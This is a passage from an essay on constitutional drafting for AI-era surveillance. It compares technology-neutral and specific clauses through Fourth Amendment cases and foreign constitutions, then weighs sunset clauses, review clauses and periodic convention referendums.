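The harder a clause is to amend, the longer people must live with a mistake in its wording. A technology-specific clause names the tool it restricts, such as facial recognition. A technology-neutral clause names the interest it protects or the harm it forbids, such as secret monitoring of people's private lives, and applies to any tool. Neutral wording usually lasts longer, but people may wait years to learn what it covers.

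### What "neutral" can mean

Lawmakers often recommend technology neutrality without agreeing on what it means, as Reed (2007) observed in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*. A neutral law can make no mention of technology, like a ban on fraud. It can also cover a particular technology but treat every version of it alike, like an electronic signatures law that accepts any method of signing electronically.

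Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, distinguishes treating competing technologies fairly from keeping a law useful as technology changes. Her example is a rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes. A fairer rule would set a maximum stopping distance and let manufacturers choose how to meet it. But that rule would still ban a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off anything it hit. Lawmakers could avoid this by enacting only the goal, "All must act so as to preserve human life", but such a loose standard would have little effect on how anyone builds cars. She advises wording a law as generally as possible while ensuring that it still works in practice.

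In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) describes a trade-off between durable wording and legal certainty. Koops suggests combining abstract and concrete rules at different levels of law and evaluating them periodically. Uncertainty does less harm in a limit on the state than in a rule for businesses, since a police officer who doubts whether a method needs a warrant can apply for one.

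### The Fourth Amendment since the telephone

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Its wording has not changed since, so the Supreme Court's rulings on it provide a long test of how well general wording applies to new technology.

| Case | Technology | Holding | When the technology was widespread | Years until protection |
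|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmstead* (1928) | Telephone wiretaps | Not a search | About 1920, when a third of households had a telephone | 47, in *Katz* |
| *Katz* (1967) | Listening device on a public phone booth | A search | As above | 47 |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone companies' records of a phone's location | A search | About 2002, when most adults had a mobile phone | 16 |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google's records of a phone's location | A search | 2013, when 56 per cent of Americans had a smartphone | 13 |

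In *Olmstead*, five of nine justices reasoned that the Fourth Amendment lists material things, and that telephone wires are no more part of a house than the highways they run along. Lawrence Lessig's *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace* describes Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent as translation, in which Brandeis identified the values the amendment originally protected and applied them to the new technology.

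The Court adopted Brandeis's view 39 years later. In *Katz*, the government argued that no search had occurred because its device was attached to the outside of the phone booth. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who was a clerk at the Court at the time, recalls in *The Constitution in Cyberspace* (1991) that only four justices were at first willing to overrule *Olmstead*, and that he had a small part in raising the number to seven. The Court declared that the amendment "protects people, not places". Since then it has asked whether the government intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy, a test that does not appear in the amendment's text.

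That test can also narrow the protection. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court allowed police to record without a warrant the numbers a person dialled, because callers already reveal those numbers to the telephone company. This reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, would leave very little private if applied to the internet. In *Carpenter*, the Court refused by five votes to four to extend it to a week of location records, because such records are so revealing and people can hardly live without a phone.

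*Chatrie v. United States* (2026) began with the robbery of a Virginia credit union in 2019. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant requiring Google to hand over location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users. Officers narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google gave them those three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that no search had taken place, because the data covered only two hours and Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service.

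On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search. The majority reasoned that even brief tracking can reveal a great deal, and that people don't give up their privacy by using a phone in ordinary ways. It left an appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but rejected the *Katz* test. He compared the location records to an electronic diary and would have asked whether they were among Chatrie's "papers or effects" (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*).

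The amendment's words have therefore outlasted several generations of surveillance technology, but people went unprotected in the meantime. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By the time of the ruling, Google had moved location histories from its servers to users' devices, so the police could no longer use geofence warrants on Google. Chatrie will probably gain nothing, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that many other apps still collect locations, and the ruling seems to cover them too, whereas a ban on searching one named Google service would not.

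The delays have become shorter, though three rulings are too few to establish a trend, and the starting dates are approximate. Even a ten-year delay would be too long for an AI system that the police replace every two or three years.

### Tribe's amendment

Tribe proposed in 1991 to put the lesson of *Katz* into the Constitution. His amendment covered the freedoms of speech, press, petition and assembly, the protection against unreasonable searches, and due process of law. Courts would have had to apply these protections in full, whatever technology people used to create, keep, change, send or control "information content". He modelled it on the Ninth Amendment, which states that the rights listed in the Constitution are not the only ones people have. Similarly, the technologies known when the Constitution was written were not the only threats to those rights. Tribe thought judges could adopt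 this principle without a formal amendment, and the country never adopted his text.

The proposal would have made *Olmstead* very hard to defend, because that decision depended on the difference between a wire and a letter. It would have helped less in *Smith* or *Chatrie*, where the government's main argument was that people had shared the information with a company. The government could make the same argument about a paper diary left with a friend. The words "information content" might also have excluded the numbers in *Smith*, since a dialled number is not what anyone said on the call.

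Tribe also discusses a harder problem, which arises when technology separates things that used to go together. The Constitution gives defendants the right "to be confronted with" the witnesses against them. In the eighteenth century this meant that defendant and witness could see each other. In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), the Court let a child testify by one-way closed-circuit television, so the defendant could see the child but the child could not see the defendant. This satisfies the clause if its purpose is only to let defendants watch their accusers, but not if it is also meant to make accusers face the people they accuse.

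Software using AI can now search everyone's messages and show an officer only the suspicious ones, so most messages are searched without a person seeing them. Drafters who want to protect people from officials "reading" their messages should decide whether a search by software counts, because the word "reading" does not settle it.

### Constitutions that name the technology

Some drafters have named the technology instead. Article 35 of Portugal's 1976 constitution gave citizens the right to know what "mechanographic" records contained about them, a reference to punched-card machines. It also banned a single national identity number and the use of computers to process data on people's political beliefs, religion or private life, except for anonymous statistics.

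Parliament revised the article in 1982, 1989 and 1997. It replaced the punched-card language with computerised files and required a statute defining personal data. The original ban on processing sensitive data was also too broad, since it made no exception for consent. The 1997 revision allowed processing with consent, or under a law with safeguards against discrimination. It also extended the article's protection to paper files, which the focus on computers had left out. The ban on a single identity number has survived every revision, probably because it names a practice rather than a machine.

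Portugal could make these corrections because two thirds of its parliament can revise the constitution every five years. The Netherlands took much longer. Its 1983 constitution protected the privacy of letters, the telephone and the telegraph, which left it unclear whether email was covered. The government proposed broader wording in 1997, but that attempt failed, and the constitution did not protect correspondence and telecommunications in general until 2022. Dutch amendments need approval before and after an election, with two thirds of the votes the second time, which makes a list of specific technologies hard to update.

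Some American states have added new words to old search clauses. In 2014 about 75 per cent of Missouri voters approved an amendment that put "electronic communications and data" alongside persons, papers, homes and effects. In 2020 nearly 89 per cent of Michigan voters approved similar wording. Neither state had changed the added words by 2025, but both amendments are recent. "Electronic data" is also a much broader term than "telegraph".

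These additions settled less than they seem to. Six weeks before the Missouri vote, the US Supreme Court had ruled in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Missouri's clause makes people secure in "their" data, and Michigan's protects the electronic data "of every person", but neither makes clear whether a record that Google keeps of someone's movements belongs to that person. A court in either state would still have to answer that question, which was the difficult one in *Chatrie*. One clear benefit of naming the technology is that a future court cannot easily repeat *Olmstead* and hold that data is not a material thing.

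### The proposed Greek clause

The Greek AI clause is still a proposal, and the next parliament can change its wording. The Associated Press translation published by The Star begins, "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society". The rest of the sentence requires that risks be mitigated and that the advantages of AI be "fully realised". The Press Project's translation requires only that they be "used". The Press Project also reports that the clause would go into Article 5, Article 5A or a new Article 5B.

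Greek courts must refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the constitution. If parliament let the police run facial recognition on every street camera in Athens, a court could cite the new clause as a further reason to demand safeguards under Article 9A, which protects personal data. A court might refuse to apply a law on the basis of the clause alone if the law allowed a dangerous use of AI without any safeguards. The clause would also help a government regulate AI companies. If a company complained that a safety rule violated its economic freedom, judges could reply that reducing the risks of AI is now a constitutional aim.

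But a court could not tell from the text who must do what. The sentence places the duty on artificial intelligence, which nobody can sue. It gives no one a claim, and it does not name a forbidden act or identify the risks that matter. It also leaves judges to choose between freedom and prosperity when the two conflict. In the Athens case, the government could argue that facial recognition makes the city safer and more prosperous, and that banning it would leave an advantage of AI unrealised. The example is plausible because Greece has already upgraded its border surveillance.

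A lasting protection should be specific about the harm and general about the technology, but the clause does the opposite. An agency could escape it by arguing that its statistical software is not AI, even if the software harmed people in the same way. When a system clearly is AI, the clause has the same weakness as a duty to preserve human life, because a government can claim that almost any policy complies. The next parliament could fix much of this by placing a duty on the state and letting individuals enforce it in court.

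### Objections to neutral wording

Paul Ohm, a law professor, argued against technology-neutral surveillance laws in the Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). He worried that a neutral law applies automatically to new technologies whose dangers nobody considered when the law passed. A technology-specific law goes out of date when the technology changes, which gives legislators a reason to examine the new technology before extending the law to it.

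US surveillance law is a problem for this argument, because legislators may not revisit a law as technology changes. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 let the government obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, since few people then left old messages on a server. Cooper (2026) argues in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* that forty years of technological change have opened gaps in the Act, and calls for technology-neutral rules.

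Ohm's argument is much stronger for powers than for protections. When a specifically worded surveillance power goes out of date, the police lose an ability they want and will ask the legislature for a new one. They have no reason to report that a specifically worded protection is out of date, because they gain an ability from it. A drafter can therefore word the prohibition generally and each exception specifically, so that the government must ask for permission to use a new tool.

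Brad Greenberg has made four objections to neutrality in copyright law, which Linford (2016) sets out and answers in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*:

- Legislators cannot predict what it will cost to apply an old rule to a new technology. Linford agrees, but doubts that Greenberg's alternative, a set of defined technology categories, would help, because it would tie the law even more closely to existing machines.
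- Neutral words have a wide band of unclear cases, and legislators may leave them unrepaired because they believe the law needs no updating. Linford replies that every category has unclear edges too, so a list of categories creates many such bands.
- Judges bring back distinctions between technologies anyway. Courts found different legal grounds for holding Napster, Aimster and Grokster liable, although all three let users download music without paying. Linford thinks categories would only move these judgements to legislators and officials.
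- A rule that treats new and old technologies alike may favour established businesses. Linford accepts that neutrality is not neutral between values, but sees it as a deliberate choice by Congress and not a pretence.

The last objection matters less for limits on the state, because the state needs no protection as an innovator. The first objection matters more, because a constitution is much harder to fix than a copyright statute. Greenberg also warns that a law that lasts can preserve values that society no longer holds, which is another reason to entrench only protections that people are likely to keep wanting.

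Technological neutrality doesn't always favour privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr defended the third-party doctrine as technologically neutral because it stops criminals from using new technology to upset the existing balance between privacy and security. The Cato Institute's *Kerr Defends Third Party Doctrine* summarises and disputes his argument. A drafter who asks only for equal treatment of old and new technology may therefore get a narrower right than intended, so it is safer to name the harm the right is meant to prevent.

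*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing general legal tools handle new technology better than "bespoke but brittle" rules, which also protect established companies from competition. That is a reasonable warning about statutes that regulate products, but it is less useful for restraining a government, since general tools left Americans without constitutional protection from wiretaps for decades.

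### One protection in three drafts

Suppose a drafter wants to protect people from AI-run surveillance. A neutral version might be:

> No public authority may, by any means, track a person's movements, relationships or beliefs unless a court has found specific reasons to suspect that person of a serious crime.

A specific version might be:

> No public authority may use facial recognition, or use machine learning to analyse phone, internet or camera records, to identify or track a person without a warrant.

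The third version combines a principle with a definition set by statute:

> Everyone has the right to be free from systematic monitoring by or for a public authority, whether people or machines carry it out, unless a court has authorised it for specific reasons. A statute shall define practices that always count as systematic monitoring. Courts shall decide whether other practices count.

Imagine two technologies that reach the police ten years later. One is software that recognises people behind a wall from how their bodies disturb radio signals. The police use it to record who visits an opposition party's office, and on another day to find hostages in a bank. The other is the personal AI assistant, which most adults have by then and which has access to their plans. The police order the company that runs the assistants to ask every assistant in the city whether its user will attend a protest.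 Each one answers yes or no, and no officer sees the users' messages.

| Draft | Radio sensing through walls | Questioning AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Protects the office's visitors, but may also stop police from finding hostages, who are not suspects | Probably forbids it, though the government could argue that one answer is not "tracking" |
| Specific | Gives no protection, because the software needs no face, phone, internet or camera record | Unclear, because an assistant's memory may not be an "internet record" |
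| Principle plus statute | Protects the visitors, and allows the rescue because a single emergency search is not systematic | Probably forbids it at once, and parliament can remove the doubt by adding it to the definition |

The specific draft would have been the easiest for police and judges to apply at first, but it fails one test and may fail the other. Adding "or any similar technology" would make it last longer, but police and judges would be much less certain how to apply it.

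The neutral draft does better, but it protects against the questioning of assistants only if a court accepts that a single answer can amount to tracking. A court might find one answer too little, and the government made a similar argument about two hours of location data in *Chatrie*. The majority rejected that argument, but Justice Samuel Alito's dissent relied partly on the short period. The hostage problem shows the drawback of wording that covers every means but allows only one exception.

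The third draft lets parliament act before the courts do. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40 year old surveillance law* points out that the US Congress can likewise protect more than the Fourth Amendment requires without waiting for the Supreme Court. Parliament could also let an independent body with technical staff add practices to the definition. Bennett Moses expects expert agencies to update rules faster than legislatures can.

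The last sentence of the draft is essential because it stops a governing majority from using a narrow definition to make the right ineffective. Parliament can make the right clearer and broader, but the courts can still protect whatever a narrow statute omits. In the worst case, parliament defines nothing, and people have roughly the protection that a neutral clause would give them, with the same delays.

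"Systematic" is the weakest word in the third draft. Officers who question a critic's assistant only once might claim that this is not systematic, even though it could seriously harm the critic. The drafter could replace the word with an exception for emergencies, which would close this gap but add more of the detail that tends to go out of date.

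## Attaching expiry dates, review dates and waiting periods

Careful wording only slows the ageing of a clause, and busy legislators seldom return to old clauses unprompted, so a drafter can set a date to prompt them. A sunset clause ends a provision on a set date unless someone renews it. A review clause requires some body to reconsider a provision by a set date, but leaves it in force in the meantime. A time lock sets a minimum wait before an amendment can start, go to another vote or finish.

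| Tool | When the date comes | If nobody acts | Who has to find the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The provision lapses unless renewed | The provision ends | Its supporters |
| Review clause | A named body must reconsider the provision | The provision stays | Its critics |
| Time lock | Amendment becomes possible | The provision stays | Its critics, who could not lawfully act sooner |

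Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that a temporary law formally differs from a permanent one only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. The legislature can always extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one. But passing any law takes much more effort than blocking one, so whoever benefits from inaction has a large advantage.

In 1789, Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution and every law should lapse after 19 years. *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2017) quotes a letter in which he argued that the power to repeal laws was not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal. James Madison answered that a government with an expiry date might leave the country without a government for a time, and that each renewal would stir up new factions. No country now has a constitution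 that expires as a whole, but several have attached dates to single provisions.

### Dates in constitutions and what followed

The US Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Article V forbade any amendment to that clause until the same year. Congress passed a prohibition in March 1807, which took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. But the fixed date gave slave traders a reason to hurry. South Carolina reopened its trade at the end of 1803, and traders landed tens of thousands of Africans there before the deadline. The date only removed the bar on Congress, so if Congress had done nothing, the trade would have stayed lawful in any state that permitted it.

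The same Constitution lets Congress fund an army for at most two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1787 that this would force members to vote openly on keeping an army, and would give the opposition regular chances to warn the public. An army large enough to threaten liberty would take years to build, so a plot to build one would have to survive several votes. Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously right, because legislators may pass a temporary measure more readily than a permanent one and look less closely at renewals.

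Congress has usually renewed the army's funding without much difficulty. In 1877, however, House Democrats refused to pay for the army without limits on its use in the South, and soldiers went unpaid for months. The next year Congress attached such a limit, the Posse Comitatus Act, to the army's funding. The Act bans using soldiers to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. Because the army's funds expired, one chamber was able to restrain the president's use of troops. The politicians who used that power wanted the troops gone partly because soldiers had protected Black voters.

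Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights, the notwithstanding clause, lets Parliament or a province declare that a law applies despite certain rights, such as free expression and equality. A declaration lapses after at most five years unless the legislature renews it. A legislature also sits for at most five years, and a declaration cannot override the right to vote, so voters normally get an election before any renewal.

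Quebec used the clause in 1988 to keep a rule requiring outdoor commercial signs to be only in French. In 1993, with the declaration about to lapse and a United Nations committee critical of the rule, Quebec allowed other languages as long as French predominated. Quebec used the clause again in 2019 for a law that bans teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols. The party that passed the law won a larger majority in 2022 and renewed the declaration in 2024. In both cases the government had to defend its decision again after an election.

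Canada's review clause achieved less. Section 49 required the prime minister to convene a conference with the provincial premiers within fifteen years, by April 1997, to review the amendment procedure. They discussed the procedure briefly at a meeting in June 1996 but did not change it, and the federal government considered the duty fulfilled.

Portugal's parliament can revise the constitution once five years have passed since the last ordinary revision, or sooner if four fifths of its members vote to begin. Böckenförde presents this as a way to avoid an absolute bar like Greece's, which blocks even urgent and uncontroversial changes for five years. Portugal used the four-fifths vote for three of its seven revisions between 1982 and 2005. All three concerned treaties or international courts, on which the main parties agreed. An early revision doesn't restart the five-year wait, so parties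 can fix an urgent problem without delaying the next ordinary revision.

Shorter waits can prevent surprise amendments. Estonia, Italy and Jamaica require about three months between two votes on an amendment. Bulgaria's parliament can amend most of the constitution with three quarters of its members, or with two thirds if it votes again two to five months later. In Albania, parliament cannot adopt an amendment within a year of rejecting one on the same topic, or within three years of voters rejecting one in a referendum. A three-month wait would have given Salvadorans time to debate indefinite presidential re-election, which their Assembly approved and ratified in a single night. It probably wouldn't have changed the result, because the ruling party's majority was so large.

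### Whether expiry dates make legislators reconsider

The USA PATRIOT Act expanded surveillance six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005.

| Date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| Late 2005 | Extended the provisions for a short time |
| March 2006 | Made 14 permanent and extended two to the end of 2009 |
| 2009 to 2011 | Extended those two four times, for periods of two months to four years |
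| June 2015 | Let them lapse briefly, then restored them until 2019 and banned the bulk collection of phone records |
| March 2020 | Let them lapse after one more short extension |

For the first ten years, Congress mostly renewed the provisions routinely. The government was secretly using one of them to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and many members of Congress didn't know that when they voted to extend it. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the programme in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the provision did not authorise it. The provision was due to expire a few weeks later, so Congress had to vote on a programme that people could now discuss. A drafter who sets an expiry date for a surveillance power should therefore also require the government to disclose, before each vote, how it has used the power. The Westminster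 Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* similarly concludes that sunsets are effective safeguards only when a substantive review accompanies them.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* (Ranchordás) reports that about half the US states adopted sunset laws for public agencies from 1976 onwards, but legislators repeatedly renewed most of the agencies. In Israel, by contrast, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that most temporary laws did expire, but Bar-Siman-Tov doubts that they led to better regulation. A law can lapse because its purpose has passed, without anyone having evaluated it.

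The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that income per person rose by about 27 per cent within ten years in states that adopted sunset laws. An effect that large is hard to believe, and excluding poorly matched states makes it much smaller. The paper also finds, more credibly, that the gains fade after about five years, perhaps because agencies learn how to survive a review.

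Scholars also disagree about whether legislators are better informed when they vote on a law again. Gersen expects them to be, because they have seen the law in operation and the fear that produced it may have faded. Kysar (2011) argues that sunsets do not usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The PATRIOT Act supports both views, since lawmakers had ten years of experience with it, but that experience was of little use while the important facts were secret.

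Drafters sometimes offer an expiry date to win over opponents. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested this by asking 1,639 American adults to judge proposed laws with and without one. Expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Legislators may behave differently, but drafters who give up a protection's permanence shouldn't assume that this will win many votes.

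### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, an ordinary law of 2024, shows how quickly a date set in law can become impractical. Its duties for many high-risk systems, including AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards on how to comply were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to The National Law Review. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

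The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which generate intimate images of people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The amendment took eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025, but it would probably have taken longer if the high-risk duties had been constitutional. Changing the EU's treaties, the nearest thing it has to a constitution, normally requires every member state to ratify, and the Treaty of Lisbon took two years from signature to entry into force. Under a bar like the Greek one, nobody could have corrected a text completed in August 2024 before August 2029. The duties would have taken effect on schedule, before the standards were finished. Regulators would probably have ignored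 many violations, and companies would have learned that they could treat constitutional duties as optional.

Constitutional status would have blocked the postponement but allowed the nudification ban, since a legislature can usually add protections by ordinary law. Anyone who considers the postponement a concession to industry will see this as an advantage, because job applicants and criminal suspects must now wait sixteen months longer for their safeguards. A drafter could keep some of that advantage by entrenching the right to safeguards and a final date for introducing them, while letting the legislature set the technical duties and choose an earlier start.

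### Choosing the interval

The earlier yearly-loss formula, in which λ is the rate at which clauses go out of date and c the yearly harm from each, also works for reviews. If a review every T years repairs everything that is out of date, a clause waits T/2 years for repair on average. With R as the cost of a review:

Yearly loss = λcT/2 + R/T

The loss is lowest when T = √(2R/λc). Let c = 1 and R = 1, so that one review adds as much to the loss as one outdated clause does in a year. The best interval is then about six years if a clause goes out of date every twenty years, and two years if it goes out of date every two. Technology that changes ten times as fast therefore shortens the best interval only to about a third, because more frequent reviews also add to the loss. This gives some support to *Law Proofing the Future*, which disputes that rapid technological change demands similarly rapid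 lawmaking.

A sunset clause adds the risk of losing the protection. Suppose opponents have a 10 per cent chance of blocking each renewal, and that losing the protection counts as a loss of 50, as an abusive repeal did in the earlier illustration. Each expiry date then adds an expected loss of 6 instead of 1. For the slow-ageing clause, the best interval grows to about 15 years, and the lowest possible yearly loss rises from 0.32 to 0.77. A review clause avoids that risk but may produce no repair. Even if only three reviews in ten lead to a repair, holding them every three years gives a slightly lower loss than the sunset clause does. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that a protection can benefit from regular review without the threat of expiry.

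Ranchordás advises matching the period to the sector's pace of change while leaving enough time to gather meaningful results. US tax credits for wind power came up for renewal every three years, but a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop, and the uncertainty slowed investment. If a government might abuse a power, the period should also include an election, so that the majority that granted the power does not renew it alone. Canada's five-year period normally includes one.

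### Calendar dates and triggers

A provision can instead depend on an event. Ranchordás describes sunrise clauses, which take effect only when a condition is met, such as driverless taxis passing certain road safety tests. The Commission proposed a similar trigger for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which would have started after a finding that standards and other support were ready, with final dates in case that took too long. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that Parliament preferred fixed dates so that companies would know when the rules applied, and Leaseurope confirms that the adopted text contains fixed dates.

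A trigger based on a measured capability would follow the technology more closely. A constitution might require a review of its privacy clause once an AI system could identify nine in ten anonymous writers in a standard test. The review would come early if progress were fast and not at all if it stalled. But the test might measure the wrong skill, a developer could make its system do badly on it, and a government could keep a better system secret.

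Computing power is easier to measure but becomes a less reliable guide to capability as methods improve. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act lets the Commission change this threshold, which would be much harder if the threshold were in a constitution.

A drafter can combine a trigger with a fixed date by requiring a review when the trigger is met or after four years, whichever comes first. The constitution could allow any one of an independent technical body, a court or a fifth of parliament to declare the trigger met, so that a government could not prevent the review by controlling the test. The trigger should only start a review, because if it ended a protection automatically, someone could remove the protection without a vote by manipulating the measurement.

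### Letting powers expire and keeping limits

The US ban on certain assault weapons shows how a sunset can end a provision that most legislators support. Congress passed the ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it, but the extension was part of a bill that then failed. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban lapsed that September.

A constitutional protection would be in more danger, because its renewal might need a supermajority. In a parliament of 300 members where amendments take two thirds, the numbers are:

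| Rule for the provision | Votes that opponents need to end it |
|---|---|
| No expiry date | 200 |
| Expiry unless 151 members renew it | 150 |
| Expiry unless 200 members renew it | 101 |

A high voting threshold makes a permanent limit on surveillance hard to repeal, but if the limit has an expiry date, the same threshold makes it hard to renew. In a 300-member legislature where renewal needs a two-thirds vote, 101 members can end the limit by refusing to renew it, even if the other 199 want to keep it. They could also demand concessions on something unrelated in return for their votes.

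The remedy is to put expiry dates on grants of power but not on limits on power. If parliament allows the police to question people's AI assistants, that permission should lapse after a few years and the general ban should apply again. Under this arrangement, the 101 members who can block renewal protect citizens. Canada's notwithstanding clause works this way, since the right remains in the Charter while the permission to override it expires. Emergency powers often carry expiry dates for the same reason.

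A provision's wording doesn't always show which kind it is. The 1808 clause limited Congress, but it protected slave traders, so its expiry let Congress end an abuse. A 1978 US law gave independent prosecutors the power to investigate senior officials, but this power restrained people close to the president, and Congress let the law lapse for good in 1999. Inspectors who can stop the state's AI systems could lose that power in the same way. Drafters should avoid an expiry date if the people a provision restrains would gain from its lapse.

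Governments can also make temporary powers permanent, as Congress did with 14 provisions of the PATRIOT Act. Or they can hide renewals in other laws; the extension before the 2020 lapse was part of a stopgap spending bill. A constitution can limit the length of each renewal and require a separate recorded vote on it.

A review clause is safer than a sunset clause for limits that will go out of date, as long as the review must involve more than a meeting. The clause could require an independent body to publish a proposed revision by a set date and parliament to vote on it within six months. The old limit would stay in force until a replacement took effect, so opponents of the limit could not end it by blocking the vote.

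## Asking the people at fixed intervals whether to hold a convention

Even a well-designed review ends with a vote in parliament, whose members may refuse any change that reduces their own power. A periodic convention question bypasses them by letting voters decide at fixed intervals whether to call a convention, a body of elected delegates who propose changes to the constitution. Fourteen US states have such a question. The argument over it goes back to Thomas Jefferson and James Madison.

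### Jefferson's nineteen years and Madison's reply

Jefferson calculated the 19 years after which he thought every constitution should lapse. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, he starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and keep what it produces without using up the property itself. His argument runs as follows:

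1. Nobody has a natural right to leave debts that bind the next occupant of his land. Otherwise he could spend several generations' income in his own lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead.
2. A society has only the rights of its members added together, so one generation cannot bind the next either.
3. Suppose a whole generation turns 21 on the same day and dies on the same day 34 years later. It can bind itself for 34 years at the age of 21, for 33 years at 22, and for one year at 54.
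4. In reality people come of age and die every day. A decision therefore binds a society until most of those who were adults at the time have died.
5. The French naturalist Buffon had published a table of 23,994 deaths by age. A society with that many births a year and those lifespans would have 348,417 people over 21. Half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years.

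He applied the limit first to public debt and then to constitutions and laws.

The number is less arbitrary than it looks because, in a population of constant size, people who had no say in a decision become half of all adults at exactly this point. But it depends on how fast people die, not on how fast the world changes. Because adults now live much longer, the same method would give more than 30 years in a rich country today. Jefferson's argument is about consent, so it gives no reason to shorten the cycle when technology moves quickly.

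Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He saw risks of new factions and a gap without any government, and he feared that a constitution revised so often would lose the loyalty people feel towards old institutions. On debt, he pointed out that the living inherit improvements as well as land, and that some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, benefit people not yet born. He also argued that because ordinary laws support most property rights, each expiry date would set off a struggle between those who wanted the old rules back and those who wanted new ones. Property would also lose value as the date approached.

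Madison's deepest objection was to the idea that only express consent counts. Jefferson assumed that a majority can bind a minority, but that rule rests on an agreement that most living people never expressly made. If silence could not count as consent, everyone who came of age would have to approve majority rule before any law bound them.

Madison's argument that people tacitly consent to a constitution they don't oppose is a strong reply to automatic expiry. It is weaker where people have no practical way to object, which was Jefferson's complaint about relying on repeal. A periodic convention question partly addresses both men's concerns, because the constitution stays in force by default but voters regularly get a chance to dissent.

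Madison would still have had doubts. *Federalist 49* (1788), which scholars usually attribute to him, criticises Jefferson's earlier plan to let any two of the three branches of government call a convention if two thirds of each agreed. It argues that the legislature could defeat such a plan by winning the support of slightly more than a third of another branch. Each appeal to the people would also imply that the government had some defect, so frequent appeals would weaken public respect for it. A nation of philosophers could do without that respect, but *Federalist 49* considers such a nation as unlikely as Plato's philosopher kings. It considers the danger of stirring up public passions even more serious. Its last objection is that popular legislators would win many of the convention's seats and then judge their own conduct.

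*Federalist 50* argues that if conventions are held at short fixed intervals, delegates will judge recent disputes while tempers are still high, and that a review ten, fifteen or twenty years away will hardly restrain politicians who badly want something now. American states later chose almost exactly those longer intervals.

### Fourteen states and 38 refusals

The first such provisions required a convention, not just a vote on whether to hold one. Dinan (2022), in *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions*, recounts that New Hampshire's 1784 constitution ordered a convention after seven years. Georgia's 1789 constitution ordered one for 1795. In 1792 New Hampshire began asking voters whether to hold a convention instead, every seven years until 1964 and every ten since. Ballotpedia's *State constitutional conventions* lists four other states with a ten-year interval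 (Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa and Rhode Island). Michigan asks every 16 years, and Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Missouri, Montana, New York, Ohio and Oklahoma ask every 20.

*The Development of the Periodic State Constitutional Convention Referendum Since America's Founding* (2025) describes three votes that this device gives the people: whether to hold a convention, who its delegates will be, and whether to accept what it proposes. The first vote is unusual because it lets the people start the process without the legislature.

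If Michigan voters had approved a convention in November 2026, they would have chosen 148 delegates, one for each seat in the state's two legislative chambers, through a primary the following February and an election in May, according to Lupher's *Should Michigan Voters Call a Constitutional Convention in 2026*. The convention would have opened on 5 October 2027, according to the Citizens Research Council (2026), a Michigan policy institute, and voters would later have decided on its proposals.

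Dinan counts 250 state conventions since the 1770s and traces 25 of them to periodic questions. The last successful question was Rhode Island's in 1984, with 53.8 per cent in favour. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists 36 votes between 1986 and 2022, none of which led to a convention. The yes share was below 35 per cent in half of them. Rhode Island's refusal in 2024 and Michigan's in 2026 brought the total to 38 votes.

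| State | Interval | Yes share in the three latest votes |
|---|---|---|
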